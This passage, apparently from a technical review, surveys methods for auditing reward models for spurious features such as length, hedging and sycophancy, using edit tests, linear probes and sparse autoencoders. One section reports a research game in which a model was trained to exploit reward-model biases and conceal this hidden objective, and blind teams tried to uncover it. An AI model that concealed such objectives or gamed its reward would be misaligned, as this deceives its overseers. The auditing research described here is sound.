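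A dataset can measure annotators' preference for a feature only if the feature differs between the two responses in some pairs. If both responses in every pair refuse or both comply, the data contain no evidence about whether annotators prefer refusals, however many pairs there are. An auditor can find such gaps before paying anyone to label the pairs, because finding them requires only the responses.

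Annotators' preferences often conflicted between the seven datasets. In LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning response was often toxic. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, annotators preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered the chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

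These are correlations with annotators' choices, but Movva and colleagues also tested the LMArena finding by changing the data. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no clear loss elsewhere. This is much better evidence that these pairs were affecting the reward model than the correlation is.

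In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each preference pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other five. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability the model gave to the recorded choice in the 20 runs that included the pair, minus the average in the five that didn't.

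Researchers found that reward models tended to memorise the training pairs in which the simpler or shorter response won. On unseen pairs, the models favoured longer and more complex responses. A test on training pairs can therefore miss a reliance on length, because the model has memorised the exceptions.

Some of the strongest predictors of memorisation don't appear in the text. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the responses, the strongest predictor was which model wrote the response. In Community Alignment, one of the strongest was the annotators' education level, which Verhoeven and colleagues attribute to a second wave of recruitment that targeted less educated people. The reward model can pick up such facts only through their effects on the text, such as a language model's style, so a search of the responses might find those effects without identifying their source. Verhoeven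 and colleagues caution that their results are associations and don't establish what causes the memorisation.

### Telling a finding from a plausible story

If you ask a language model why some answers scored higher than others, it will usually give a reason, whether or not it is the right one. You can rule out many of the wrong reasons by testing them on new prompts and by editing the text.

*RewardExplainer* requires a similar edit test in both directions before it accepts a candidate. It also keeps only candidates from pairs where the reward model disagrees with a human preference. Using human preferences avoids relying on a language model's opinion of what is undesirable, which can be wrong. For example, one of the 17 candidates in Wang and colleagues' search was a suggestion to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing the user distress, which some people would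 consider good advice.

The edits themselves can mislead. To save money, Wang and colleagues generally compare an original answer with a single rewrite. Reber and colleagues showed that this design can confuse the effect of a feature with the effects of the rewriter's other changes. Wang and colleagues told the rewriters not to correct mistakes, and a language model that graded how little else had changed gave most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10. Even so, their tests would miss an unintended change that all three rewriters tend to make.

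An auditor can estimate how often this happens by asking the rewriters for small edits that add no particular feature and running those pairs through the same tests. If 5% of these placebo edits pass, an auditor who tests 320 candidates should expect about 16 to pass even if none of the features matters.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran a similar check on film reviews. Words such as "terrible" predict a negative label because they express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. Replacing them without changing the opinion should barely affect a good classifier. Their method had enough examples to test 13 such cues across two datasets, and it correctly flagged none of them as exploited by the classifiers. This is reassuring, but if the 13 tests were independent, even a method with a 21% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms about one time in twenty.

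### Searching for a bias that someone planted

None of these checks shows how many biases a search has missed. To measure that, someone has to plant a bias and see whether auditors find it. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this with a policy instead of a reward model. They trained a language model on synthetic documents describing biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it, and three worked out its hidden objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

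The game involved only one model and four teams, which is too few to give a reliable success rate. The teams also had an advantage over an auditor of a reward model, because the policy had learned to show the biases in its own responses. A reward model only returns scores, so an auditor can't detect a bias without scoring a response that contains the feature.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a public version of the model and its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others could test their own auditing methods on it. But anyone can now look up the answer, so a new test is blind only if the auditors don't know which model they have.

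## Is a spurious feature a single direction inside the network?

The tests so far need only texts and scores. An auditor who has the reward model's weights can also look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to a score. If length or hedging corresponds to a single direction in the activations, the auditor can measure the feature along that direction and perhaps remove it without retraining the model.

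### Features as directions

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in this space. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

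*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has good counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some place the numbers they add on a spiral. The weak version is well supported, but an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular feature of a particular model is a direction.

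Whether a feature looks like a single direction can also depend on how the auditor describes it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" pieces from "yours" with 99% accuracy. The theoretical results that Lee and colleagues survey don't show whether spurious features are single directions in reward models, because those results cover the last layer of networks that predict the next token.

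### Building a probe and removing it

Fein and colleagues build their linear probes from contrast pairs. For hedging, they write the same answer twice, once plainly and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They run both versions through the reward model and record the activation h at the last token of the final layer, just before the small layer that produces the score. They then average the activations of the hedged answers (h⁺) and of the plain ones (h⁻), subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

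p = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻) / ‖mean h⁺ − mean h⁻‖.

This is a difference-of-means probe. To remove the feature, they subtract the part of each activation that lies along p, which is called null-space projection:

h_null = h − α (p·h) p.

The product p·h measures how far the activation h extends along the probe p, and α sets the strength of the removal. At α = 1, the activation has no component left along p. To remove several features, the method first makes the probes perpendicular to one another and then subtracts the activation's component along each.

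Suppose activations have only two coordinates, with a long answer at (4, 3) and a short one at (1, −1). Their difference is (3, 4), which scales to the unit vector p = (0.6, 0.8). If the score is the first coordinate plus half the second, the long answer scores 5.5 and the short one 0.5. Removing each activation's component along p moves both answers to (1.12, −0.84), where they each score 0.7.

If removing the probe's direction equalizes the average scores on the pairs used to build the probe, that is no evidence that the feature is a single direction. In many reward models, the last step is linear, so the score is w·h + b, where h is the activation and the weights w and constant b are fixed. Removing a fraction α of the activation along the probe's direction p then changes the score by −α (p·h)(w·p), a bonus or penalty proportional to the probe's reading, p·h. At α = 1, the two groups of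 answers used to build the probe have the same average activation and therefore the same average score, however the network represents the feature. *LEACE* (2023) proves the related result that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have equal averages. Evidence for a single direction has to come from other inputs and from what else the removal changes.

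### Length

Fein and colleagues tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa and four newer ones, three from the Skywork V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. For each question in a set of grade-school mathematics questions, they collected a concise right answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a verbose rewrite of the right answer (477 words). The length probe is the average difference between the verbose and concise right answers. A model without length bias should rank the right answer above the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or verbose. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model ranked the right answer higher, before and after removal.

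| Reward model | Concise right answer | Verbose right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa's 83.7% score had little to do with mathematics, since the model does no better than guessing on either form once the length direction is removed. The newer models have the opposite problem and lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the right answer is verbose. Removing the direction recovers most of that loss for three of them, but the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B is not statistically significant. A language model wrote the verbose answers, so the newer models may partly be penalizing clumsy padding, and the probe may capture some of that too.

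The same probe also worked on RewardBench 2, whose prompts go well beyond mathematics. DeBERTa's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 0.369 to 0.441, which can happen even when a repair works. A reward model can penalise length and still correlate positively with it, as the earlier score of correctness − 0.3 × length does, and removing the penalty then raises the correlation. An auditor who judged the repair by this correlation alone would have concluded that it made the bias worse.

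Best-of-N is a more practical test. With 64 candidate answers per prompt and a new probe built from the longest and shortest responses to general instructions, removal cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics questions, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of this came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. (Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested the probe under optimisation.)

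Removing these directions reduced general accuracy only slightly. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 before any removal and at least 69.3% after every removal, including when the length, position and hedging probes were removed together. Fein and colleagues count a drop of less than five points as acceptable, which is lenient, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. But no model lost more than 2.3 points under any removal.

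### Hedging and stated confidence

Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at ranking it above a plainly stated wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After removal, the drop was below 2 points for every model, and two models were slightly more accurate with the hedge.

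Removal made the reward models prefer hedged answers on some questions but not all. On one of the four question sets, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the plain version of the right answer in 98.8% of the questions it could answer and 87.2% of those it couldn't. After removal, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. The penalty on hedging had masked a useful signal about which questions the model could answer.

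A related experiment appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model should favor higher confidence labels on questions where it picks the right answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the label with the highest reward and whether the model picked the right answer, at different strengths of removal.

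| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubles the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B but destroys most of it in the two Llama-based models, whose confidence directions presumably carry more information about correctness. The collapse at a strength of 1.5 probably occurs because removal replaces a bias towards high confidence with one towards low confidence. Removal multiplies the part of the activation along the probe by 1 − α, so a strength of 1.5 reverses that part and halves its size. No single strength suits all five models, so an auditor has to choose one for each model and check it on questions that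 weren't used to choose it.

### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues call a bias low-complexity if removing a direction largely corrects it, and high-complexity if it does not. They count length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases. Position bias means that accuracy depends on where the right option appears in a list. Their two high-complexity examples are sycophancy, here meaning agreement with whatever answer the user suggests, and a preference for the style of particular language models.

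Sycophancy was measured by adding "I think the answer is" and a suggested answer to questions that the reward model could otherwise answer correctly. The models favoured wrong suggestions between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time, and correct ones between 60% and nearly 100% of the time.

The sycophancy probe is the average difference between answers that agree with the user and answers that don't. Removing it often reduced harmful agreement, but usually made the model worse in other ways. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, AllenAI-Llama-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36%. But on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer only 37% of the time, down from 83%. On the mathematics questions, its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

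The measure of model style was how typical each response was of a given language model compared with nine others. Its correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. These correlations don't control for response quality, so some of the preference could be for better answers.

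### Does a failed removal show that a bias is complex?

Removing a feature can weaken the reward model's preference for right answers, even if the feature is exactly one direction. In the two-coordinate example, suppose a right answer differs from a wrong one by (2, 0), which raises its score by 2 points. Removing the length direction shrinks that advantage to 0.8 points, because the length direction overlaps with the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one.

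He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable when the unwanted feature is associated with the label one wants to keep. Applied to sycophancy, the argument is short. Suppose that after removal, the average activation is the same for agreeing and disagreeing answers, both among right answers and among wrong ones. The average then depends only on whether the answer is right, so

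(agreeing average) − (disagreeing average) = β × [(right average) − (wrong average)],

where β is the share of agreeing answers that are right minus the share of disagreeing answers that are right. If users are right more often than chance, β will usually be positive. To make agreement linearly undetectable overall as well, the left side must be zero, and so must the difference between right and wrong averages. Removal must therefore either erase the linear trace of correctness or leave agreement detectable among answers that are equally correct. Nothing in the argument depends on how complex the representation of agreement is.

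One option is to stop trying to make the feature undetectable overall and remove only the differences that remain when correctness is held fixed. He and colleagues did the equivalent with chest X-ray embeddings, to hide the presence of a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis, and recovered most of the accuracy lost through ordinary removal.

The length and hedging probes of Fein and colleagues hold correctness fixed, since the two responses in each pair are both right or give the same answer. Their sycophancy pairs keep the user's suggestion and change the answer, so agreement can change together with correctness. Comparing the two groups of biases is therefore unfair. A closer equivalent of the length probe would keep one wrong answer fixed and change whether the user had suggested it.

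Evidence from language models suggests that the choice of pairs matters. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, computed a single direction from all agreeing and disagreeing responses of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used it to push the model towards disagreement. This reduced agreement with both sides of matters of taste, such as cats against dogs, by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The pooled direction affected both kinds of agreement even though they occupied largely different parts of the activation space.

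Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed one direction for agreement with true claims and another for agreement with false ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the two were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.99). By layer 25, their similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and adding the second direction made the model agree with false claims while barely affecting its agreement with true ones. From layer 30 onward, the directions partly realigned. If reward models behave similarly, the final layer, where Fein and colleagues place their probes, is a poor place to separate the two directions.

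An earlier experiment did use the middle layers of a reward model. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found that a probe trained only on opinion questions flagged all agreement as sycophantic, so they added questions with known answers and labelled responses to them sycophantic only if the user and the response were both wrong. Probes in layers 12 to 25 classified more than 90% of test examples correctly. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the score of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and used the adjusted score to choose feedback on poems by best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the user's stated opinion of the poem influenced the feedback less under the adjusted score and more under the original one. Because poems have no right answer, this result doesn't show that the adjusted score still rewards agreement with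 users who are correct.

Fein and colleagues also support their split with evidence that doesn't depend on rewards. They train a linear classifier to detect a feature from the final-layer activations, project out the direction it uses, and train another classifier on what remains. They score the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the feature above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models.

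| Feature | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong users versus right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Hedging fits the idea of a single direction well. But position and style look similar, although Fein and colleagues classify one as low-complexity and the other as high-complexity. The highest figure remaining after projection, 0.77, is for length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. They attribute it to length being encoded along several directions. They may be right, but by the theorem in *LEACE*, projecting out the difference between the class averages would have left no linear trace of length in the fitting data. The 0.77 may therefore partly reflect which direction the classifier used.

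Unlike the other rows, the sycophancy row compares agreement with wrong users to agreement with right users, so it can't show whether agreement itself is a single direction. The low figures suggest that the two kinds of agreement look alike in the final layer, and Fein and colleagues read them as a sign of a shared direction. Agreement could therefore be a single direction and still be impossible to remove safely at that layer. Pooling answers to different questions may also hide a difference that is present in the scores, since Skywork-Qwen-8B agrees with right users 96% of the time and with wrong ones only 24%.

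The split is therefore a useful guide to which biases this particular repair can fix, but poor evidence about how the network represents them. A bias that resists one probe might need a better set of pairs, an earlier layer or several directions. (Learning theorists call a function that depends on its input only through a few directions a subspace junta.) Successfully removing a bias doesn't show that it has a direction of its own either, because several biases may share one. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that responses exploiting length bias and those exploiting sycophancy occupy almost the same region of a reward model's activation space, and that a detector trained on either kind also detects the other.

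## Can sparse autoencoders show which features set the score?

A linear probe can find only a feature that the auditor has already named, because someone has to write the contrast pairs for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from the activations without anyone naming features first. The auditor then picks out the directions that affect the score and tries to work out what each responds to.

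### How a score becomes a sum

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M.

Training adjusts the matrix W, the offset b and the directions dᵢ to minimize the squared distance between h and ĥ. TopK sets all but the K largest numbers to zero. Other designs keep every positive number but add a penalty, λ times the sum of the zᵢ, to the training loss. Either way, the SAE has to describe each activation with a few of the M directions in its dictionary. Papers usually call these directions "features", but an auditor still has to establish whether any of them corresponds to a feature of the text.

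Many reward models compute the score from the final activation as w·h + c. If e is the reconstruction error h − ĥ, the score becomes

score = (c + w·b) + Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·e.

Each term in the sum except the last is the contribution of one item. The last term is the part of the score that the dictionary leaves out, and it can matter a lot even when e is small. Suppose the activation has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the score depends only on the second. A dictionary that reproduces the first coordinate and ignores the second explains 99% of the variance in the activations and none of the variance in the score. An auditor should therefore run the reward model on the reconstructions and check that the scores barely change.

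The formula works only at the last layer. For a dictionary trained on an earlier layer, the auditor has to delete features and rerun the rest of the network to see how the score changes.

### SARM, SparseRM and SAFER

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) removed the error term by computing the reward from the items alone. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of Llama-3 models with about a billion tokens of web text, using only the last token of each sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionary has 65,536 items, of which 192 can be active at once. They then discarded the layers above the middle one, froze the encoder, and trained the lower layers and one weight wᵢ for each item on 80,000 preference pairs. The score of the finished model, SARM, is exactly Σ zᵢwᵢ.

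The version built from the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than all twelve models Zhang and colleagues compared it with (the Skywork V2 models were not among them). Writing the score as a sum of sparse items therefore need not reduce accuracy. But the version still scored 68.4 when its trained encoder was replaced with a random one, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that the items are meaningful.

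GPT-4o named the items after reading passages that activated them. The item "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080, and "harmful actions and advice" has −0.00088. But two of the three passages printed for "calculations and programming" end in a boxed answer, the same cue that marks the right answer in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. One of the three for "ethical considerations" is a stock offer to answer further questions. Either item might reward a surface habit, which an auditor could check by adding or removing the box or the closing line.

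Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the feature most associated with safety. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and stayed nearly the same elsewhere. The change can only affect answers on which the feature is active, so the experiment shows where the feature is active on a benchmark that wasn't used to select it. It doesn't show what the feature responds to in those answers, which could be a refusal phrase.

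*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained sparse autoencoder (SAE) to choose directions for a small reward model. It runs preferred and rejected answers through an ordinary language model and compares how often each SAE feature is active in the two groups. It keeps the 128 features most skewed towards preferred answers and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. A network with one hidden layer then computes the score from the inner products of the language model's activation with the 256 corresponding directions.

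With about 1,000 training pairs per task, SparseRM was more accurate than the other reward models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and beat most of them on two safety datasets, while training less than 1% as many parameters. But its scores are hard to explain. A feature's inner product is rarely zero even when the SAE leaves that feature inactive, and the hidden layer can combine the 256 numbers in complicated ways. Knowing that a feature was selected therefore doesn't tell an auditor how it affects any particular score.

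Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, start from a finished reward model and use its items to alter the training data. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an SAE with 16,384 items on the activations. For each item, they added up its activation over all chosen answers (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻) and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

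where C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across items, keeps rarely active items from getting extreme values. GPT-4o rated the top items for relevance to safety, and 32 got the highest rating. Shi and colleagues used these to find the pairs in which the chosen answer looked much safer than the rejected one, reversed the labels on some of them and retrained. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for the smaller model, which started at 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat.

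| How they chose the pairs to reverse | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap in reward | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the 32 safety items | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The items clearly pick out pairs that matter for safety and for little else. Deleting the 4% of pairs that looked worst by the same measure had a much less striking result, raising safety accuracy by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. Neither experiment shows that the SAE was necessary, because a language model asked for the clearest refusals might have chosen mostly the same pairs.

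For an audit of spurious features, SAFER has two drawbacks. The measure s compares an item with the annotators' choices, so an item can have a high s even if the reward model ignores it. The GPT-4o filter also discards the items an auditor would most want to see, those that separate chosen from rejected answers for reasons unrelated to safety.

The top-ranked feature also shows that the names can be unreliable. GPT-4o describes it as marking harmful or discriminatory content, but its s is +0.59, which would mean it is more active in the chosen answers. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of harm, including refusals that mention what they are refusing.

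### Would reading the answers have worked as well?

In an earlier, informal experiment, researchers looked directly for features that change the reward. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. They took the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, used a gradient-based approximation to shortlist 300 features, then deleted these one at a time.

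Some results showed flaws in the reward model. It penalised web addresses and the words "I don't know", and it gave a correct answer a higher score if someone added "Thank you. No problem!" It also rewarded telling users they were right. Deleting the matching autoencoder features usually closed only part of the gap in reward, so other features, or the reconstruction error, accounted for the rest.

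A reader asked whether the SAEs were worth the trouble, since people already find length bias by reading highly scored answers, noticing what they have in common, and editing an answer to check. The reply was that an SAE also helps with the checking. Shortening an answer may also remove its final punctuation, and the SAE can show that a second feature relevant to the reward has changed.

That is an advantage over a contrast pair alone, but the experiment didn't compare the two approaches. Wang and colleagues later found the preference for triple spaces without looking inside the model. The blind auditing game doesn't settle the comparison either, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights.

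### Good reasoning, or just a finished answer?

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how easily an SAE feature can seem to mark quality. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it read them. They measured how well the two groups separated with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 for two that overlap. The score was 0.005 with all the features. It was 0.79 when they used only the features that individually separated the groups and applied a plotting method that pulls clusters apart.

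Simpler explanations account for these items nearly as well as "good reasoning" does. Among the high-reward solutions, 99% contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others, and all closed their reasoning block, compared with 83% of the others. A classifier that used only these two cues and length reached an AUC of 0.70. One that counted words and short phrases reached 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out text.

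Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the items mostly track whether a solution is complete. This conclusion fits the first two figures. But the word-count classifier did just as well after they removed the answer-formatting words, and the 0.70 has a margin of ±0.20. So differences in vocabulary, perhaps due to the problem's subject or difficulty, probably matter as well.

They also tried an SAE trained on ordinary text. None of its items passed the selection threshold, and even its 50 most discriminating items gave a silhouette of only 0.02. The figure of 0.79 therefore depends on training the SAE and selecting its items on the same 2,000 solutions it then separates. An auditor should retest the selected items on new answers, as Wang and colleagues did with their candidates, and run a word-count classifier for comparison.

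### Do named parts mean what their names say?

SAE features get their names only after training. In ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the names come first. It has 19 output heads with names such as helpfulness and verbosity, each trained to predict ratings of the quality it is named for. A second network sets each head's weight for a given prompt. Because the heads are trained to match their names, those names should be more reliable than the names of SAE features.

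An informal audit in 2026 measured how often each head gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. Only one of the 19 heads reached the audit's 65% threshold on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 reached it on RewardBench. The verbosity head scored the preferred answer higher in 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs. It could still measure verbosity, since people may prefer the less wordy answer.

A better test uses HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for five qualities. The audit used 200 pairs of answers whose verbosity ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, while the other four ratings differed by at most one. The verbosity head ranked 95% of these pairs correctly. On pairs built the same way for helpfulness, the helpfulness head ranked 67% correctly, which is better than chance. However, its scores have a rank correlation of 0.94 with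 those of the correctness head, so the two heads measure almost the same thing.

The audit also reports that linear probes on the final activations could predict whether each head's score was high or low. The probes were bound to succeed, because each head is a linear function of those activations. Their success therefore doesn't show whether a head measures the quality it is named after.

SAE items need the same targeted test, and some recent methods include it. *SteerRM* (2026) writes pairs of answers that differ in format, looks for the items that respond to the difference, and suppresses them in existing reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) trains chosen items to track length, sycophancy and confidence, because a sparse decomposition doesn't by itself determine which item represents which attribute. Both methods label items reliably because they start from a list of suspected attributes,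 but they give up the main attraction of an SAE, which is that it can reveal attributes nobody suspected.

### Feature absorption

Even an item with an accurate name can miss some of the cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that SAE items that seem to track a general feature fail to activate on some of its instances, because a more specific item activates instead. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of an item for words starting with S that might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

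The sparsity constraint causes feature absorption. *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* proves this for a pair of features in which one implies the other, such as "elephant" and "animal". In a reward model, the pair could be advice to see a doctor and hedging, assuming that such advice always counts as a hedge. Let f₁ be the direction for hedging and f₂ a perpendicular direction for the medical content. A general hedge then has activation f₁, and advice to see a doctor has f₁ + f₂.

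One possible dictionary has the items f₁ and f₂, and medical advice activates both. A second, absorbing dictionary replaces f₂ with f₁ + f₂, and its encoder switches the first item off when medical content is present. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, but training favours the absorbing dictionary because it uses only one active item for medical advice. On these answers, a penalty on the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1, or to about 1.41 if training fixes every direction's length at 1. Under TopK, the absorbing dictionary frees one of the K places for another item.

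Now suppose that the reward model subtracts 0.5 for hedging and adds 0.2 for medical content:

| Answer | Explanation with separate items | Explanation with absorption | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hedge | hedging −0.5 | hedging −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Advice to see a doctor | hedging −0.5, medical +0.2 | medical −0.3 | −0.3 |

Both explanations add up to the right score. From the second, an auditor would conclude that the model penalizes medical advice but not the hedging in it. Deleting the hedging item would then leave the penalty on medical hedges in place. The reward model determines the total and the effect of moving an activation along a given direction, but how the total divides among items depends on the dictionary.

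In *toy models of feature absorption in saes*, absorption also happens when two features tend to occur together but neither always implies the other, if the sparsity penalty is strong enough. Matryoshka SAEs force the first items in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. This makes general items less likely to miss cases they should cover, but these SAEs still rely on sparsity.

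### How much depends on the dictionary?

The auditor also has to choose the dictionary's size and how many items can be active, and *A is for Absorption* found that the match between items and probe directions depends on both. As a dictionary grows, an item for mathematics may split into items for algebra and geometry. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) adds that larger dictionaries may learn narrow combinations of concepts to improve sparsity, rather than just concepts that the smaller ones missed. If the reward for length spreads over 50 narrow items, each one's contribution may be too small for an auditor to notice, even though their combined effect is large.

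Even with the same settings, SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to break up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

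In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 items, on the small language model GPT-2 to see which items reappeared across runs. On average, an item had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most items reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Removing the items that rarely reappeared had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's next-word predictions. As a group, these items covered much the same subspace in each run, so the SAEs were dividing it up in different ways.

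This result suggests a simple check, which is to train several SAEs and distrust any item that appears in only one, but the check could discard the spurious cues an auditor is looking for. The unstable items mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words, which are typical spurious cues. Gerasimov and colleagues also didn't test reward models, and a cue that hardly matters for predicting the next word may matter a lot for a reward.

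Readable items are not strong evidence of a good dictionary either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) made artificial activations from known components. Three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of these components, while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, they compared trained SAEs with versions that had random directions or random activation patterns. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. An auditor who finds a plausible name for an item, and even changes the score by deleting it, may therefore have found nothing that random directions wouldn't also provide. Running the same analysis on a random dictionary would show how often such results arise by chance.

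### Compared with a linear probe

When the auditor already suspects a particular feature, a linear probe is usually the better tool. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with strong conventional probes across 113 datasets and concluded that the advantages reported in earlier work were illusory. The SAE features also performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data, which is a serious weakness in an audit because a policy's outputs change as it trains. Newer designs have helped only a little. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) reports clear gains over older SAEs on SAEBench but only marginal ones on the same 113 datasets.

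These comparisons all start from a labelled feature, so they don't test whether an SAE can reveal a feature that nobody has thought of. A fair baseline for that is a language model that reads highly scored answers and proposes candidate features, as in Wang and colleagues' search. An auditor could give both methods the same reward model with planted biases and the same budget for testing, then count the biases each one finds.

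## When does a model that uses few features generalise to new data?

The methods described so far give an auditor a list, usually incomplete, of the features a reward model uses. Learning theory shows that if the full list is short, then under certain conditions the model stays accurate on new data, however much the rest of the input changes. The theorems are about binary classifiers, but they also apply to reward models if we treat them as classifiers of pairs of responses. If a reward model's score uses k features of each response, the resulting classifier uses up to 2k features of the pair.

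### The classic bound

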